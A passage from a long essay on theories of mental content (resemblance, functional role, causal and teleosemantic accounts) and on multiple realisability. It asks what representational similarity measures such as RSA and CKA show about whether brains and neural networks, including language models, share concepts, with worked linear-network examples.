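2. Take the same number of internal states and pair each with one of the objects, in any way you like.
3. Define a new relation among the states. One state has this relation to another whenever the first state's object is heavier than the second state's object.
4. The states now have exactly the same structure under the new relation as the objects have under "is heavier than".

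This argument depends only on the number of states. Three states form nine ordered pairs (counting each state paired with itself), so there are $2^9=512$ possible relations among them. Any relation among three objects in the world will match one of the 512. More generally, Bueno and Meier say that any structure can be made to fit if there are enough objects. Following Rudolf Carnap, they propose that only real physical relations should count.

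In *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, Lutz (2017) distinguishes two readings of the objection. If Russell meant only that some relations or other have a certain structure, his claim reduces to one about the number of objects. If our knowledge singles out a particular structure, his claim is far from trivial, although it doesn't identify the objects.

The second reading fits measurements of geometry better. Researchers who compute an RSA score have already fixed the relation and the pairing of states, so the score can come out low, as it did for systems A and C, and Newman's argument does not make a high score trivial. The difficulty returns when they infer what the states are about, because different parts of the world can have the same layout, as with Churchland's maps. In system A, dog and wolf are closest together, followed by wolf and car, then dog and car. The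 distances between Washington and Baltimore, Baltimore and Philadelphia, and Washington and Philadelphia come in the same order. The distances in A thus have a perfect rank correlation with those between the cities, but nobody would say that A represents the cities.

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto mention two standard ways to narrow down a structure's content: by what the system uses the structure for, or by what the structure was selected for. They think the more basic problem is that resemblance may not amount to content at all. The height of the tide varies systematically with the position of the moon, so people can use tides to draw true or false conclusions about the moon. But the tide itself is not a claim about the moon that could be true or false.

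### Structures that a system uses

In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2014) argues that a structural match can help to fix content only if the system exploits it. This requires that the system's processing responds to the relation among its states, and that the corresponding relation in the world matters to what the system does.

The alarm calls of vervet monkeys show what the requirement excludes. Vervets have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so one can define a relation among the calls that matches this order. But a monkey that hears the eagle call doesn't compare it with the other two calls, so the match plays no part in its behaviour. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus are a better candidate. Each of these neurons is most active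 when the rat is in a certain location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. If the rat uses this pattern to work out short routes to food, it exploits a match between the pattern and the layout of its surroundings. (Segundo-Ortin and Hutto doubt that rats really plan routes this way.)

Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies Shea's requirement to models that learn from text alone. (He is not the Williams who connected RSA with CKA.) There is plenty of evidence that such models' states resemble parts of the world. In some language models, for example, colour words produce states whose arrangement is modestly similar to that of the colours themselves. Iwan Williams gives two ways this could happen without the models representing colours. The resemblance could be a coincidence.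 Or the models could be exploiting a resemblance between their states and the statistics of colour words, and those statistics happen to resemble the arrangement of colours.

Whether a model exploits a match depends partly on whether the relation among the states affects the model's later processing. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found some evidence that it can. In the models they studied, adding a certain vector to the state for "Poland" changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The same vector often worked for other countries, though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The relation here is an offset, a step with a particular length and direction. Iwan Williams considers it an open question whether language models also respond to distance in general. This matters for RSA, which compares distances and ignores direction.

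The second part is whether the model succeeds because its states match the world. A frog's brain states might by chance match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that match would not explain how the frog catches flies, even if its brain were sensitive to the relation. Iwan Williams proposes testing language models by changing a model's geometry to fit either the real relations between countries and capitals or the statistics of the words, and seeing which change improves performance more. The two differ in cases such as Australia, which people may mention more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra.

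Chen and colleagues ran part of such a test in 2023. They pushed two models' states for cities away from those matching the cities' true locations, and the models became much worse at naming the country each city is in. Pushing the states towards the true locations helped only slightly. This is good evidence that location-like structure affects the models' answers. But the researchers didn't make the corresponding changes for word statistics, so the second explanation remains possible.

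Under Shea's requirement, a match between two systems is therefore better evidence of a shared concept when both systems use the distances that the index compares than when neither does. People sometimes seem to use the distances among their own brain states. When a person judges how alike objects are, the peculiarities of those judgements tend to follow the peculiarities of those distances.

Without Shea's requirement, the two thinkers in the Twin Earth case have the same concept, and it applies to both liquids. Their states resemble H₂O and XYZ equally well, since the two liquids have the same relations to everything the thinkers can detect. With the requirement, the answer depends on what explains the thinkers' success. The person on Earth found H₂O and the double found XYZ, but both also found something that quenches thirst. If that shared property explains their success, they may have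 the same concept.

### Content as functional role

Functional-role theories, which Gilbert Harman and Ned Block helped develop, hold that a state's content depends on what causes it and what it leads to, especially the inferences a thinker draws from it. These theories work best for words such as "and". The concept of "and" doesn't have to resemble anything, because someone understands the word if they infer "it is dark" from "it is cold and it is dark", and are willing to combine the two claims when they know each separately.

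According to conceptual role theories, two systems share a concept if it plays the same role in both. This condition is strict, because no two people draw all the same inferences about dogs. Defenders can either accept similar roles as enough or treat only certain connections as essential. A graded index of geometric similarity appears to suit the first option.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied the view to language models in 2022. They argued that models trained on text probably capture important aspects of meaning, because meaning comes from the relations among internal states. They said researchers have to examine how a model's states relate to one another to find out what they mean, because knowing its architecture, training data and training objective isn't enough.

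If they are right, geometry should record at least part of a state's meaning. There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this within a single system. Suppose the readout $f$ is smooth, in the sense that moving a state by one unit never changes the output by more than $L$. Then for any two states $x$ and $y$,

$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

States that are close together must therefore have similar effects, unless $L$ is large, in which case even a small distance allows very different effects. States that are far apart can also have exactly the same effect, because the readout may not depend on the direction in which they differ.

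Distance also captures inference poorly. Being a dog implies being an animal but not the reverse, whereas the distance between "dog" and "animal" is the same in both directions. (A readout might still recover the direction of the inference from where the states lie.) Words with opposite meanings cause a similar problem. "Hot" and "cold" often lie close together in models of word meaning because people use them in similar sentences, even though calling the soup hot rules out calling it cold.

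The comparison between systems leaves out even more. Suppose two robots have exactly the states of system A. One approaches anything whose first coordinate is positive, which includes the dog and the wolf but not the car, and the other runs away from those same things. Every index still gives the pair a perfect score. On a functional-role theory, these states have different roles and may well have different contents.

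Whether the two thinkers in Putnam's example share a concept depends on how far the concept's role extends. Block's roles stop at the surface of the body, so the two thinkers' roles are identical. He added reference as a second component of meaning, so that the thinkers could share a role but differ in reference. Harman's roles include the thinker's surroundings, so the two roles differ because one involves H₂O and the other XYZ. A measure of geometry is more useful on Block's version, since everything that makes up the role is at least inside the system.

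### Causes and histories

Causal theories start from the simpler idea that a state is about dogs because dogs cause it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a difficulty that Fodor raised for this idea in 1987, which he called the disjunction problem. In poor light, a horse may cause the same state as a dog. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about dogs or poorly lit horses, and the horse hasn't caused an error. A related difficulty is explaining why the state is about the dog rather than other causes in the same chain, such as the light the dog reflects or the image on the retina.

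Matching geometry doesn't help with the disjunction problem. Suppose two systems both place a dimly lit horse among the dogs. Both might represent it as a dog and be mistaken, or both might have a concept that covers dogs and dimly lit horses and be correct. Or one system could be mistaken and the other correct. The distance matrices are the same in all three cases, so we can't use the match to decide between them.

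Fodor's own solution was that a dimly lit horse causes the state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing the state, dimly lit horses would stop too, but dogs would go on causing it even if horses didn't. This may be right, but it concerns what would happen if the causal connections were different, and a matrix of actual responses doesn't contain that information.

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske instead explain a state's content by its function, an approach known as teleosemantics. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that did so helped animals survive. Similarly, a state may have the function of tracking something because tracking it was useful in the past. Frogs snap at small dark things that fly past, and this habit was useful because most of those things were flies, which frogs could eat. On one version of the theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore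 made a mistake, even though the pellet produced exactly the same state as a fly would. According to teleosemantics, two systems share a concept if their states have the function of tracking the same thing.

Iwan Williams uses an approach of this kind to determine what tasks language models have. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone knew. A model that answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people will write. Its training determines which task it has. Initial training rewards probable text, while later training on human ratings rewards answers that people consider honest and helpful. He concludes that only the later training gives a model tasks that involve getting the facts right.

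This argument has a gap, because the people who rate the answers in his example probably haven't heard about Kraków either, so they would reward "Warsaw". Ratings could therefore give a model the function of matching what raters believe. Still, if training determines function, two models could have identical geometry for countries and capitals but represent different things, because one learned only to predict text and the other also learned to answer correctly.

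Davidson's Swampman is the extreme case of history making a difference. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by accident, an exact physical copy of a human being. The copy has the same geometry as the original, along with the same functional organisation. But it has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on classical teleosemantics its states have no content. A network whose random starting weights happened to equal those of a trained network would be in the same position. (A copied file of trained weights would not, because the copy exists as a result of the training.)

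Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts, and they take the example as an objection to the theory. Shea partly accepts the consequence. According to Landau and Keren, he thinks Swampman would lack settled content at first but would acquire it by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. This view can also apply to AI systems, since they can acquire functions through training even though they didn't evolve. But it still implies that two systems with identical geometry can differ in what they represent, or in whether they represent anything, until the newer one has learned.

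Putnam concluded that the thinkers on Earth and Twin Earth mean different things by "water". This fits causal theories best, since H₂O caused one thinker's states and XYZ caused the other's. Teleosemantics implies the same if the function of each thinker's states was to track the particular liquid in their environment, but if it was to track whatever quenches thirst, the two thinkers share a concept.

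Comparisons between people and language models may involve a real case like Twin Earth. A person's states for colours come from seeing colours, while a text-trained model's states come from colour words. If the statistics of the words have the same structure as the colours, the two sets of states can match closely even though they have different causes. One could reply that people wrote the text after seeing colours, so colours are also among the causes of the model's states. But this argument for shared content requires tracing those causes as well as finding a match.

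### When the researcher's question matters

The theories discussed so far treat content as a fact about the system and its surroundings. Hacohen and Vishne argue in *Neural Representations Without Original Content* that the content of neural representations depends partly on what researchers want to explain. They limit the claim to representations as neuroscientists use the term and leave open whether thoughts have content of their own.

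Their main example is an experiment by Mante and colleagues from 2013. Two macaques watched moving dots, some red and some green, and a cue on the screen told them whether to report the main direction of movement or the main colour. Mante and colleagues recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex and found that most responded to a mixture of features. Across the whole group, however, movement and colour corresponded to roughly perpendicular directions in activation space. Hacohen and Vishne explain how this can work with two neurons and two features, $X$ and $Y$:

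$$n_1=\tfrac12X+\tfrac12Y,\qquad n_2=\tfrac12X-\tfrac12Y$$

Neither neuron's activity alone determines $X$ or $Y$, but their sum gives $X$ and their difference gives $Y$, so the pair of activations tracks both features.

Hacohen and Vishne then argue that to represent something is to represent only that thing. If a green object moving left triggers a state, the state is mistaken if it represents red but correct if it represents "red or moving left". If one state represents both movement and colour, each content must therefore hold relative to something different, such as a different function or a different later use. The state has both functions at once, and they think nothing in nature singles out one of them. Researchers single one out when they decide to study movement or colour.

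The last step is the weakest. A state could represent movement for one later process and colour for another without anyone choosing between them, just as a hill can be north of one town and south of another. One could also treat the two directions in activation space as two separate vehicles. Mamak and Miłkowski use the same experiment to support nearly the opposite conclusion, that a brain can classify one pattern of activity in several ways at once and check the results against each other without help from researchers.

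The example still shows a problem with overall similarity scores, whichever theory of content is right. In the two-neuron case, the squared distance between two states is half the squared difference in $X$ plus half the squared difference in $Y$. Suppose a second pair of neurons mixes movement with size as the first mixes movement with colour. If all three features vary independently and over equal ranges, the squared distances in the two systems have a correlation of about 0.5. If the experimenter doubles the range of movement, the correlation rises to about 0.94, although the systems still have only movement in common. Researchers would call this a good match if they were interested in movement and a bad one if they were interested in colour.

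If Hacohen and Vishne are right, whether two systems share a concept depends on the research question. Matching geometry is evidence that one interpretation will work for both systems. In the Twin Earth case, a psychologist explaining why both people reach for a glass when they are thirsty can say they have the same concept, but someone asking which liquid each is talking about needs to say they have different ones.

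### Applying the theories to convergence between AI models

Two papers from 2026 apply this literature to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that AI models are converging on a shared model of reality. Landau and Keren accept that models may be developing similar and useful structures, but object to the stronger conclusion that the models' states represent a single underlying reality, because matching geometry doesn't determine what the states represent. A better case for that conclusion would identify which internal states carry content, explain how they contribute to success and failure at tasks, and trace their effects on later processing. Landau and Keren recommend studying networks' internal mechanisms to do this.

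This is a good argument against treating a match as proof of shared content, but it gives no particular reason to think that AI models lack content, since the disjunction problem arises for human brains too. The problem is also different from the finding that similarity scores can run high by chance in large models, though Landau and Keren connect the two. Correcting for chance shows how much two geometries really match, but even a real match leaves open whether a state is about dogs alone or about both dogs and dimly lit horses.

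Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, are more impressed by the match itself. They separate five claims that people tend to run together:

- Different systems share a common structure.
- The amount of shared structure is growing.
- The shared structure represents the world accurately.
- Its accuracy is increasing.
- It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

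They defend the first claim, reject the last, and take no position on the other three. In one argument, they note that the English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar neighbours in their respective spaces, namely the words for serpents and monsters, even though there are no dragons for either word to represent. They also cite John Locke's experiment in which room-temperature water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and hot to a hand that has been in cold water. If "hot" and "cold" partly describe how we feel, a shared structure for these words needn't reveal anything fundamental about the world.

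These arguments count against the claim about fundamental reality, but a defender of convergence could make the weaker claim that systems converge on a model of what people write and draw, which should include dragons. Dragons are harder to explain on theories that say each concept gets its content by resembling real things or being caused by them. Functional-role theories can explain them easily, since "dragon" can play the same role in English and Portuguese without referring to anything.

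Ramidi and Scharp think the shared structure needs a theory of how representations get their meaning, and they sketch one. Things that occur together in human experience, such as mountains and trails, tend to occur together in what people write and photograph. Models trained on text and models trained on images therefore learn similar patterns. In their view, words and images have meaning because of these patterns and because human experience of the world caused them in the right way.

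The causal condition means that geometry isn't sufficient for meaning on their theory either. Models trained on Twin Earth's texts could have the same vectors as ours, but those texts would derive from people's experience of XYZ. The condition also applies to Ramidi and Scharp's version of a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In the original, an octopus taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages, but Bender and Koller argued that it would never understand the word "coconut". Ramidi and Scharp reply that an octopus with a camera could work out what the words refer to by finding a mapping between the structure of its images and that of the messages. This might work, but only if the octopus already knows what its images are of. The mapping can extend reference from images to words, but it doesn't explain how the images came to refer to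 anything.

Ramidi and Scharp acknowledge that shared human origins limit what the match can show. Ordinary cameras record only light that humans can see, and people choose what to photograph and write about. A match between models trained on such data is therefore weak evidence that an alien intelligence would develop the same concepts. But the common origin supports the narrower claim that the models share concepts with each other or with people, because on causal and historical theories a common origin is one requirement for sharing a concept.

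| Theory of content | What sharing a concept requires | What a geometric match supports |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance alone | Corresponding places in structures that resemble the same part of the world | Shared structure, but many parts of the world may fit it |
| Resemblance that the system uses | The same, and both systems rely on the resemblance to succeed | A shared concept, if both systems use the distances compared |
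| Functional role | The same or similar causes and effects (on Harman's version, including things outside the system) | Part of a shared role, with the readout left out |
| Causes and history | States that the same things cause, or that have the function of tracking the same things | Little by itself, more if the two systems' histories are similar |
| Interpretive | One interpretation that suits both systems for a given research question | That such an interpretation may be available |

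## The same function with different geometry: multiple realisability and its mathematical form

On several theories of content, two systems can have matching geometry without sharing a concept. If two systems can also share a concept while their geometries differ, a low similarity score doesn't refute the claim that they share one. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s that minds can be in the same state despite differing in structure, and researchers have recently proved a version of this for neural networks.

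### Hunger in people and octopuses

Putnam made the argument in 1967, against philosophers who held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. An octopus can presumably be hungry, although its nervous system is very unlike a human one. If being hungry meant being in a particular state of the human brain, an octopus could never be hungry. Putnam thought it more plausible that hunger is a functional state. A lack of food brings it on, and it makes the animal look for food. (Functional-role theories of content apply the same idea to concepts.)

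Multiple realisability is the philosophical claim that physically different systems can realise, or physically implement, the same kind of mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be realised by a brain state in mammals, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial. Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in 1974. People can pay with coins, cheques or strings of shells, so a law of economics about payments need not correspond to any single law of physics. One system might also realise the same state in different ways at different times, as a brain could before and after an injury.

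These arguments are about physical differences, but representational geometry leaves out most of those. If engineers copied a brain into silicon, unit for unit, the copy would have exactly the same distance matrix as the brain. Someone could therefore accept Putnam's point about the octopus and still believe that hungry octopuses and hungry people have the same geometry. A counterexample to that belief would be two systems that do the same thing but have different distances among their internal states.

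### How finely to describe minds and brains

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that multiple realisability looks plausible only because philosophers describe minds coarsely and brains finely. People and octopuses share hunger if it is described very abstractly, for example as a state that leads to looking for food, but they differ in which foods they seek, how they seek them and under what conditions. An equally abstract description of their brains might also put them in the same state. A detailed description would distinguish both their brain states and their kinds of hunger.

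Bechtel and Mundale argue against multiple realisability by pointing to how neuroscientists identify brain areas. Early in the twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann compared the brains of 55 species and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Modern imaging studies fit different people's brains to a common map and average the results. The average would show little if each brain did the same job in a different place. This is good evidence that human brains share a large-scale layout. It tells us less about octopuses and nothing about computers, and Bechtel and Mundale limit their conclusion to living things.

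One can describe a psychological capacity in increasing detail, from vision to colour vision to colour vision based on three kinds of receptor. The blog post *What is “the grain problem”?* asks what the corresponding series of descriptions for brains would be. Representational geometry offers one answer, because researchers can compare distances at different levels of detail. At a coarse level, Townsend's small face networks matched in function and geometry, but they differed in which people lay close together. If Bechtel and Mundale are right, a finer description of function should also distinguish these networks, perhaps by which people each one confuses.

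The philosophers Polger and Shapiro set stricter conditions in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*. Two things realise the same kind in different ways only if one scientific classification groups them together and another separates them. The features that separate them in the second classification must be among those that unite them in the first, and the difference must exceed the ordinary variation within the kind. For example, two crows' wings with different numbers of feathers don't count as different ways of realising a wing. Polger and Shapiro think many supposed cases fail these conditions, because the two systems either aren't psychologically the same or differ only as individuals of the same kind do.

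In the comments on Polger and Shapiro's post, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objects that they have looked at unpromising examples. He points to the reflex that steadies our eyes when we move our heads, which has to adjust as the head grows from infancy to adulthood. Aizawa expects natural selection to favour mechanisms that keep a function constant while the parts change. Polger and Shapiro reply that multiple realisation was meant to stop neuroscience from explaining psychology, and that nobody thought this kind of variation would do that. They admit that the disagreement could be partly verbal.

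Interpreting a similarity score requires knowing how much two systems can differ internally when their function is the same. Whether those differences count as multiple realisation matters little, because a score can fall even from a difference that Polger and Shapiro would call mere variation, such as an extra copy of one unit.

### Whether geometry belongs to the function

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, propose a test of whether a quantity computed from a network's internal states is a property of the function the network computes. If one can change the quantity by rewriting the network's parameters without changing its outputs, the quantity is a property of the parameters and not of the function.

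Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can compute the same function with different internal geometry. A transformer determines which earlier words to use by taking inner products between "query" vectors and "key" vectors. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix, and every key by the transpose of that matrix's inverse, leaves all these inner products unchanged but can greatly change the angles among the keys. A researcher who measured those angles would be measuring something that doesn't affect the model's output.

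One can object that training produces one particular network, and its geometry is a fact about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that the geometry is then a property of the network and its training together, so researchers need to show that it is stable across training runs before attributing it to anything more general.

Another possible reply is that psychology is about how a system works as well as what it outputs, so geometry might matter as part of the mechanism. But Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that RSA with Euclidean distance and RSA with correlation distance pick out different types of mechanism in a network and a brain, and that researchers have no agreed reason to think one of them is more relevant to recognising objects. Geometry could still be part of the mechanism, but someone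 would have to show which geometry.

### A network whose geometry can change freely

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, make the argument exact for a two-layer linear network. Such a network multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get a hidden state, then multiplies the hidden state by a second matrix $W_2$ to get the output. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged, because

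$$W_2Q^{-1}\,QW_1\,x=W_2W_1\,x$$

but the hidden state changes from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$.

Suppose $W_1$ and $W_2$ are both the identity matrix, so the network reproduces its input. Consider the three inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The table compares this network with two others that have the same function. The stretched network uses $Q=\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$, which multiplies the first coordinate by 10. The sheared network uses the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1).

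| Network | Hidden states of items 1, 2 and 3 | Distance 1–2 | Distance 1–3 | Distance 2–3 | RSA with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretched | (10, 0), (0, 1), (10, 1) | 10.05 | 1 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Sheared | (1, 0), (1, 0.1), (2, 0.1) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 | −1.00 |

In the original network, item 3 is equally near the other two. In the stretched network, it is near item 1 only. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances is about 0.50, while rank correlation gives 0.87 and linear CKA gives 0.80. In the sheared network, the two items that were farthest apart are now the closest pair. Linear prediction still gives all three networks a perfect score. Computation on encrypted data is an extreme case of computing the same function with a different geometry.

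This example is harder to answer with Bechtel and Mundale's argument than the octopus is. The three networks give the same output for every input, so even the most detailed description of their outputs can't distinguish them. Each hidden state in the stretched network is also caused by the same input, and causes the same output, as its counterpart in the original. If this role makes it the state it is, as functional-role theorists hold, the two networks share their states despite their different geometry.

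### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues worked out every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible error on a given training set, provided the hidden layer isn't too narrow. They grouped these solutions into four classes, some of which contain others.

| Class | What the weights achieve | Geometry of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | The lowest possible error on the training data | Almost any |
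| Least-squares | The same, with the smallest overall map $W_2W_1$ | Almost any |
| Minimum representation norm | The same error, with the least hidden activity and the smallest readout weights combined | The training data determine one similarity matrix |
| Minimum weight norm | The same error, with the smallest weights in the two layers combined | The training data determine one similarity matrix |

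Braun and colleagues call a geometry task-specific if the training data determine it, and task-agnostic if it depends on which of many possible sets of weights the network has. Solutions with minimum representation norm and solutions with minimum weight norm (where "norm" means the sum of squares) are both task-specific, but their similarity matrices usually differ. Two networks with the same function can therefore score below 1 even if both geometries are task-specific, because the networks may minimise different norms.

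To show how much freedom the general class allows, Braun and colleagues took a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy and chose a solution in which the items' hidden states form the outline of an elephant. The network still solves the task perfectly, though its similarity matrix is unrelated to the hierarchy.

Braun and colleagues repeated the demonstration with a nonlinear network of 1,024 hidden units that recognises handwritten digits. After training, they adjusted the network until its hidden activity for 1,024 images, laid out as a picture, resembled two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image. This result is weaker because it preserves the network's choice of digit but not its exact output. However, they also made changes that preserve the output exactly, and the resulting similarity matrix was again unrelated to the task.

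Two systems can also have the same geometry but compute different functions, like the two robots that had identical states but opposite behaviour. In the original network, replacing $W_2$ with a matrix that swaps the two outputs leaves every hidden state unchanged but gives the wrong answer for items 1 and 2. A network can learn a new function this way, by changing only its readout.

Braun and colleagues also simulated networks moving at random among solutions with the same function. When task-agnostic networks were involved, RSA scores rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Linear prediction was only slightly better at distinguishing pairs with the same function from pairs with different functions. Its scores depended mainly on the class of solution, and were lowest when a task-specific network was used to predict a task-agnostic one. In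 such a population, a high or low score hardly changes the odds that two networks have the same function.

The simulations may also show one system realising the same function in different ways over time. Neuroscientists have found that the activity patterns behind a stable behaviour can drift. Braun and colleagues fitted a decoder to a network's hidden states, and it soon failed as the network drifted, though the network's own output never changed. However, this drift need not change the geometry. If the states only rotate, the distances between them stay the same even though a fixed decoder fails.

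### What noise adds

If so many geometries are possible, we need to explain why trained networks and brains often have similar ones. Braun and colleagues looked for advantages that only task-specific networks have. Networks with the same product $W_2W_1$ have the same error on any data, even if their hidden layers are very different. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise is therefore unique to task-specific networks.

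Noise in the weights is different. Random errors in $W_1$ pass through the readout, so they do more damage when the readout weights are large. Random errors in $W_2$ multiply the hidden activity, so they do more damage when that activity is large. If $h_i$ is the hidden state for input $i$, and one scales the noise in the two layers suitably, the expected extra error is proportional to

$$\sum_i\lVert h_i\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$$

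plus a constant. This sum is 6 for the original network in the example, about 203 for the stretched one and about 207 for the sheared one. The stretched network has very large hidden activity, and the sheared one needs readout weights of 10 to undo the shear.

The networks that minimise the sum are exactly those with minimum representation norm, and they all have the same similarity matrix. So if a system has to be as robust as possible to noise in its own weights, the task determines its geometry. In the example, the lowest possible sum is about 5.5, and the distances in a network that reaches it correlate perfectly with those in the original network.

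This partly rescues Bechtel and Mundale's argument. The three networks have the same function if "function" means outputs under ideal conditions. If it also includes how well the outputs survive damage to the weights, the networks differ in function as well as geometry. But geometry and robustness don't correspond one to one, because the stretched and sheared networks are almost equally fragile and their distances are very different.

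The result also concerns the best possible robustness, but real systems only need to be robust enough. Stretching the first coordinate by 1.2 instead of 10 raises the sum from 6 to about 6.6 and gives an RSA score of 0.94. A system under moderate pressure to be robust would have roughly the geometry of the task, with some variation.

Such pressure is plausible, because synapses fluctuate and many training methods penalise large weights or favour small ones without an explicit penalty. Braun and colleagues trained their digit network from small random weights, and it had a task-specific geometry before they altered it. However, they describe this tendency as a bias of particular systems, not a general principle. A match between two systems may therefore be evidence that both are economical or robust, as well as any evidence it gives that they compute the same thing.

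### Networks with nonlinear units

Modern networks are nonlinear, which rules out most choices of $Q$. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied what freedom remains in networks with one hidden layer. They took the known ways of changing such a network's weights without changing its function, and proved that all of them affect the hidden layer through three operations or their reversals:

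- adding units whose effects on the output are zero or cancel out
- duplicating a unit and dividing its outgoing weight among the copies
- scaling a unit's activity and adjusting its outgoing weight to compensate

Positive scaling works for ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. But duplicating units can have much the same effect without any scaling of their activity. Replacing the first hidden unit of the original network above with 100 copies, each with a hundredth of the outgoing weight, changes the distances exactly as multiplying its activity by 10 did. Polger and Shapiro would probably regard extra copies of a unit as they regard extra feathers, but the copies make a large difference in RSA.

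Theiss and colleagues measured similarity by correlating matrices of inner products. For a fixed function, they proved that the range of possible scores against any reference, such as a brain recording, grows with the number of hidden units until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on the function. If there are no more inputs than input dimensions plus one, as with 100 ordinary photographs, the limit is almost always the full range from −1 to 1. For 100 photographs, 4,949 hidden units beyond the minimum are always enough to reach the limit. With that many, someone could bring a network's score arbitrarily close to a perfect match or a perfect mismatch with the recording without changing any of the network's outputs.

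The proof establishes that such networks exist, but not that training would find them, and the networks needed for the extreme scores would be strange. Theiss and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, all networks with the smallest total weights for a given function have the same geometry, however many units they have. In these networks, the extra features disappear, and each remaining feature affects the geometry in proportion to its contribution to the output.

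### The case for contravariance

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins defended a more optimistic view in 2024, which they call the contravariance principle. They argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so systems that succeed at a hard task are likely to resemble each other. For example, almost any network can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but few can sort photographs into a thousand categories. Cao and Yamins thought this would explain why networks trained on difficult visual tasks come to resemble the visual system of primates.

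If a harder task is one with more requirements, then by definition fewer systems will satisfy it, but those systems need not be alike. In a linear network, every task can be solved with hidden layers that are stretched or sheared versions of one another. Making the task harder reduces the number of acceptable functions but leaves many ways to carry out each one. Theiss and colleagues make a similar objection and add that in practice models grow with the difficulty of their tasks, which gives them room for more variation.

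Yamins and Aran Nayebi try to close this gap in *Contravariance Theory*. They distinguish weak from strong alignment between networks. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a shift turns one network's states into the other's. In strong alignment, individual units correspond one to one, apart from a change of scale. They prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, the units that matter for the task must be strongly aligned at the earlier layer.

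The reason is easiest to see with ReLU units. A ReLU unit bends the network's function at the inputs where it switches on, and the bend also appears in the next layer if that layer uses the unit. An invertible linear map can't remove or create a bend, so if such a map relates the next layers of two networks, both layers must bend at the same inputs. Each network therefore needs a unit that switches on at those inputs.

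Their second result, which they call zippering, requires agreement only at the final layer. If the networks contain no redundant units, agreement there forces agreement at the layer before, and the argument repeats back through the network. Together the theorems imply that economical solutions to a hard task have largely the same units. They depend on several assumptions:

- The two networks agree at the final layer, up to a linear map and a shift.
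- The task requires most of the units in each layer, and later layers use them.
- No unit in a layer duplicates what the others do.
- The weights don't belong to a set of exceptional cases that a random choice would almost never hit.
- For approximate agreement, errors don't grow too much from one layer to the one before.

Even then, the conclusion doesn't cover raw RSA or CKA scores. Two networks can have the same units but different numbers of copies of each. Linear prediction can correct for this difference, but RSA can't. *Contravariance Theory* divides the similarity matrix into a core that depends on the task and a remainder that comes from copies and other irrelevant differences, and acknowledges that the remainder can dominate the score. Its mathematics therefore agrees with that of Theiss and colleagues, but the two papers disagree about how economical real systems are.

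### Whether trained networks and brains meet the assumptions

Yamins and Nayebi argue that many trained networks use a large share of their units. A common vision transformer has layers of 768 and 3,072 units, which isn't a lot for recognising everything in ordinary photographs. Language models also keep improving as they get larger. This is reasonable evidence that some of the added units are useful, but many could still be redundant.

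The theorem about adjacent layers doesn't require full economy. If a task requires 2,000 of a layer's 3,072 units, the theorem guarantees a match for at least 65 per cent of the layer's units. But nobody knows how many units a task requires in a real network. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating this by removing units or by retraining networks with narrower layers.

Some experiments fit their view. According to *Contravariance Theory*, Thobani and colleagues found in 2025 that image networks with different random starting weights nearly match under a linear map before each layer's nonlinear step, match less well after it, and match more closely again at the next layer. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks made the activity of recurrent networks more alike over time, even as their weights became more different. Townsend's face networks fit less well, because the small ones agreed far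 less than the large ones despite having less room for redundancy. But the networks also varied in size, and recognising ten or fifteen people may be too easy a task for contravariance to apply.

Agreement at the final layer is a strong assumption, because two networks can choose the same label for every image without their final layers being linear functions of each other. The elephants in the digit network show how much can vary when only the labels have to match. The guarantee for approximate agreement also weakens quickly with depth. If the error could double at each layer, the squared error could grow by a factor of 1,024 going back five layers from the final one. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate the actual factors.

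They also leave open whether training tends to produce the exceptional weights for which zippering fails. Randomly chosen weights would avoid these with probability 1, but training doesn't choose weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no particular reason to expect training to produce them, and no one else has given a reason, so this is probably a smaller worry than redundancy.

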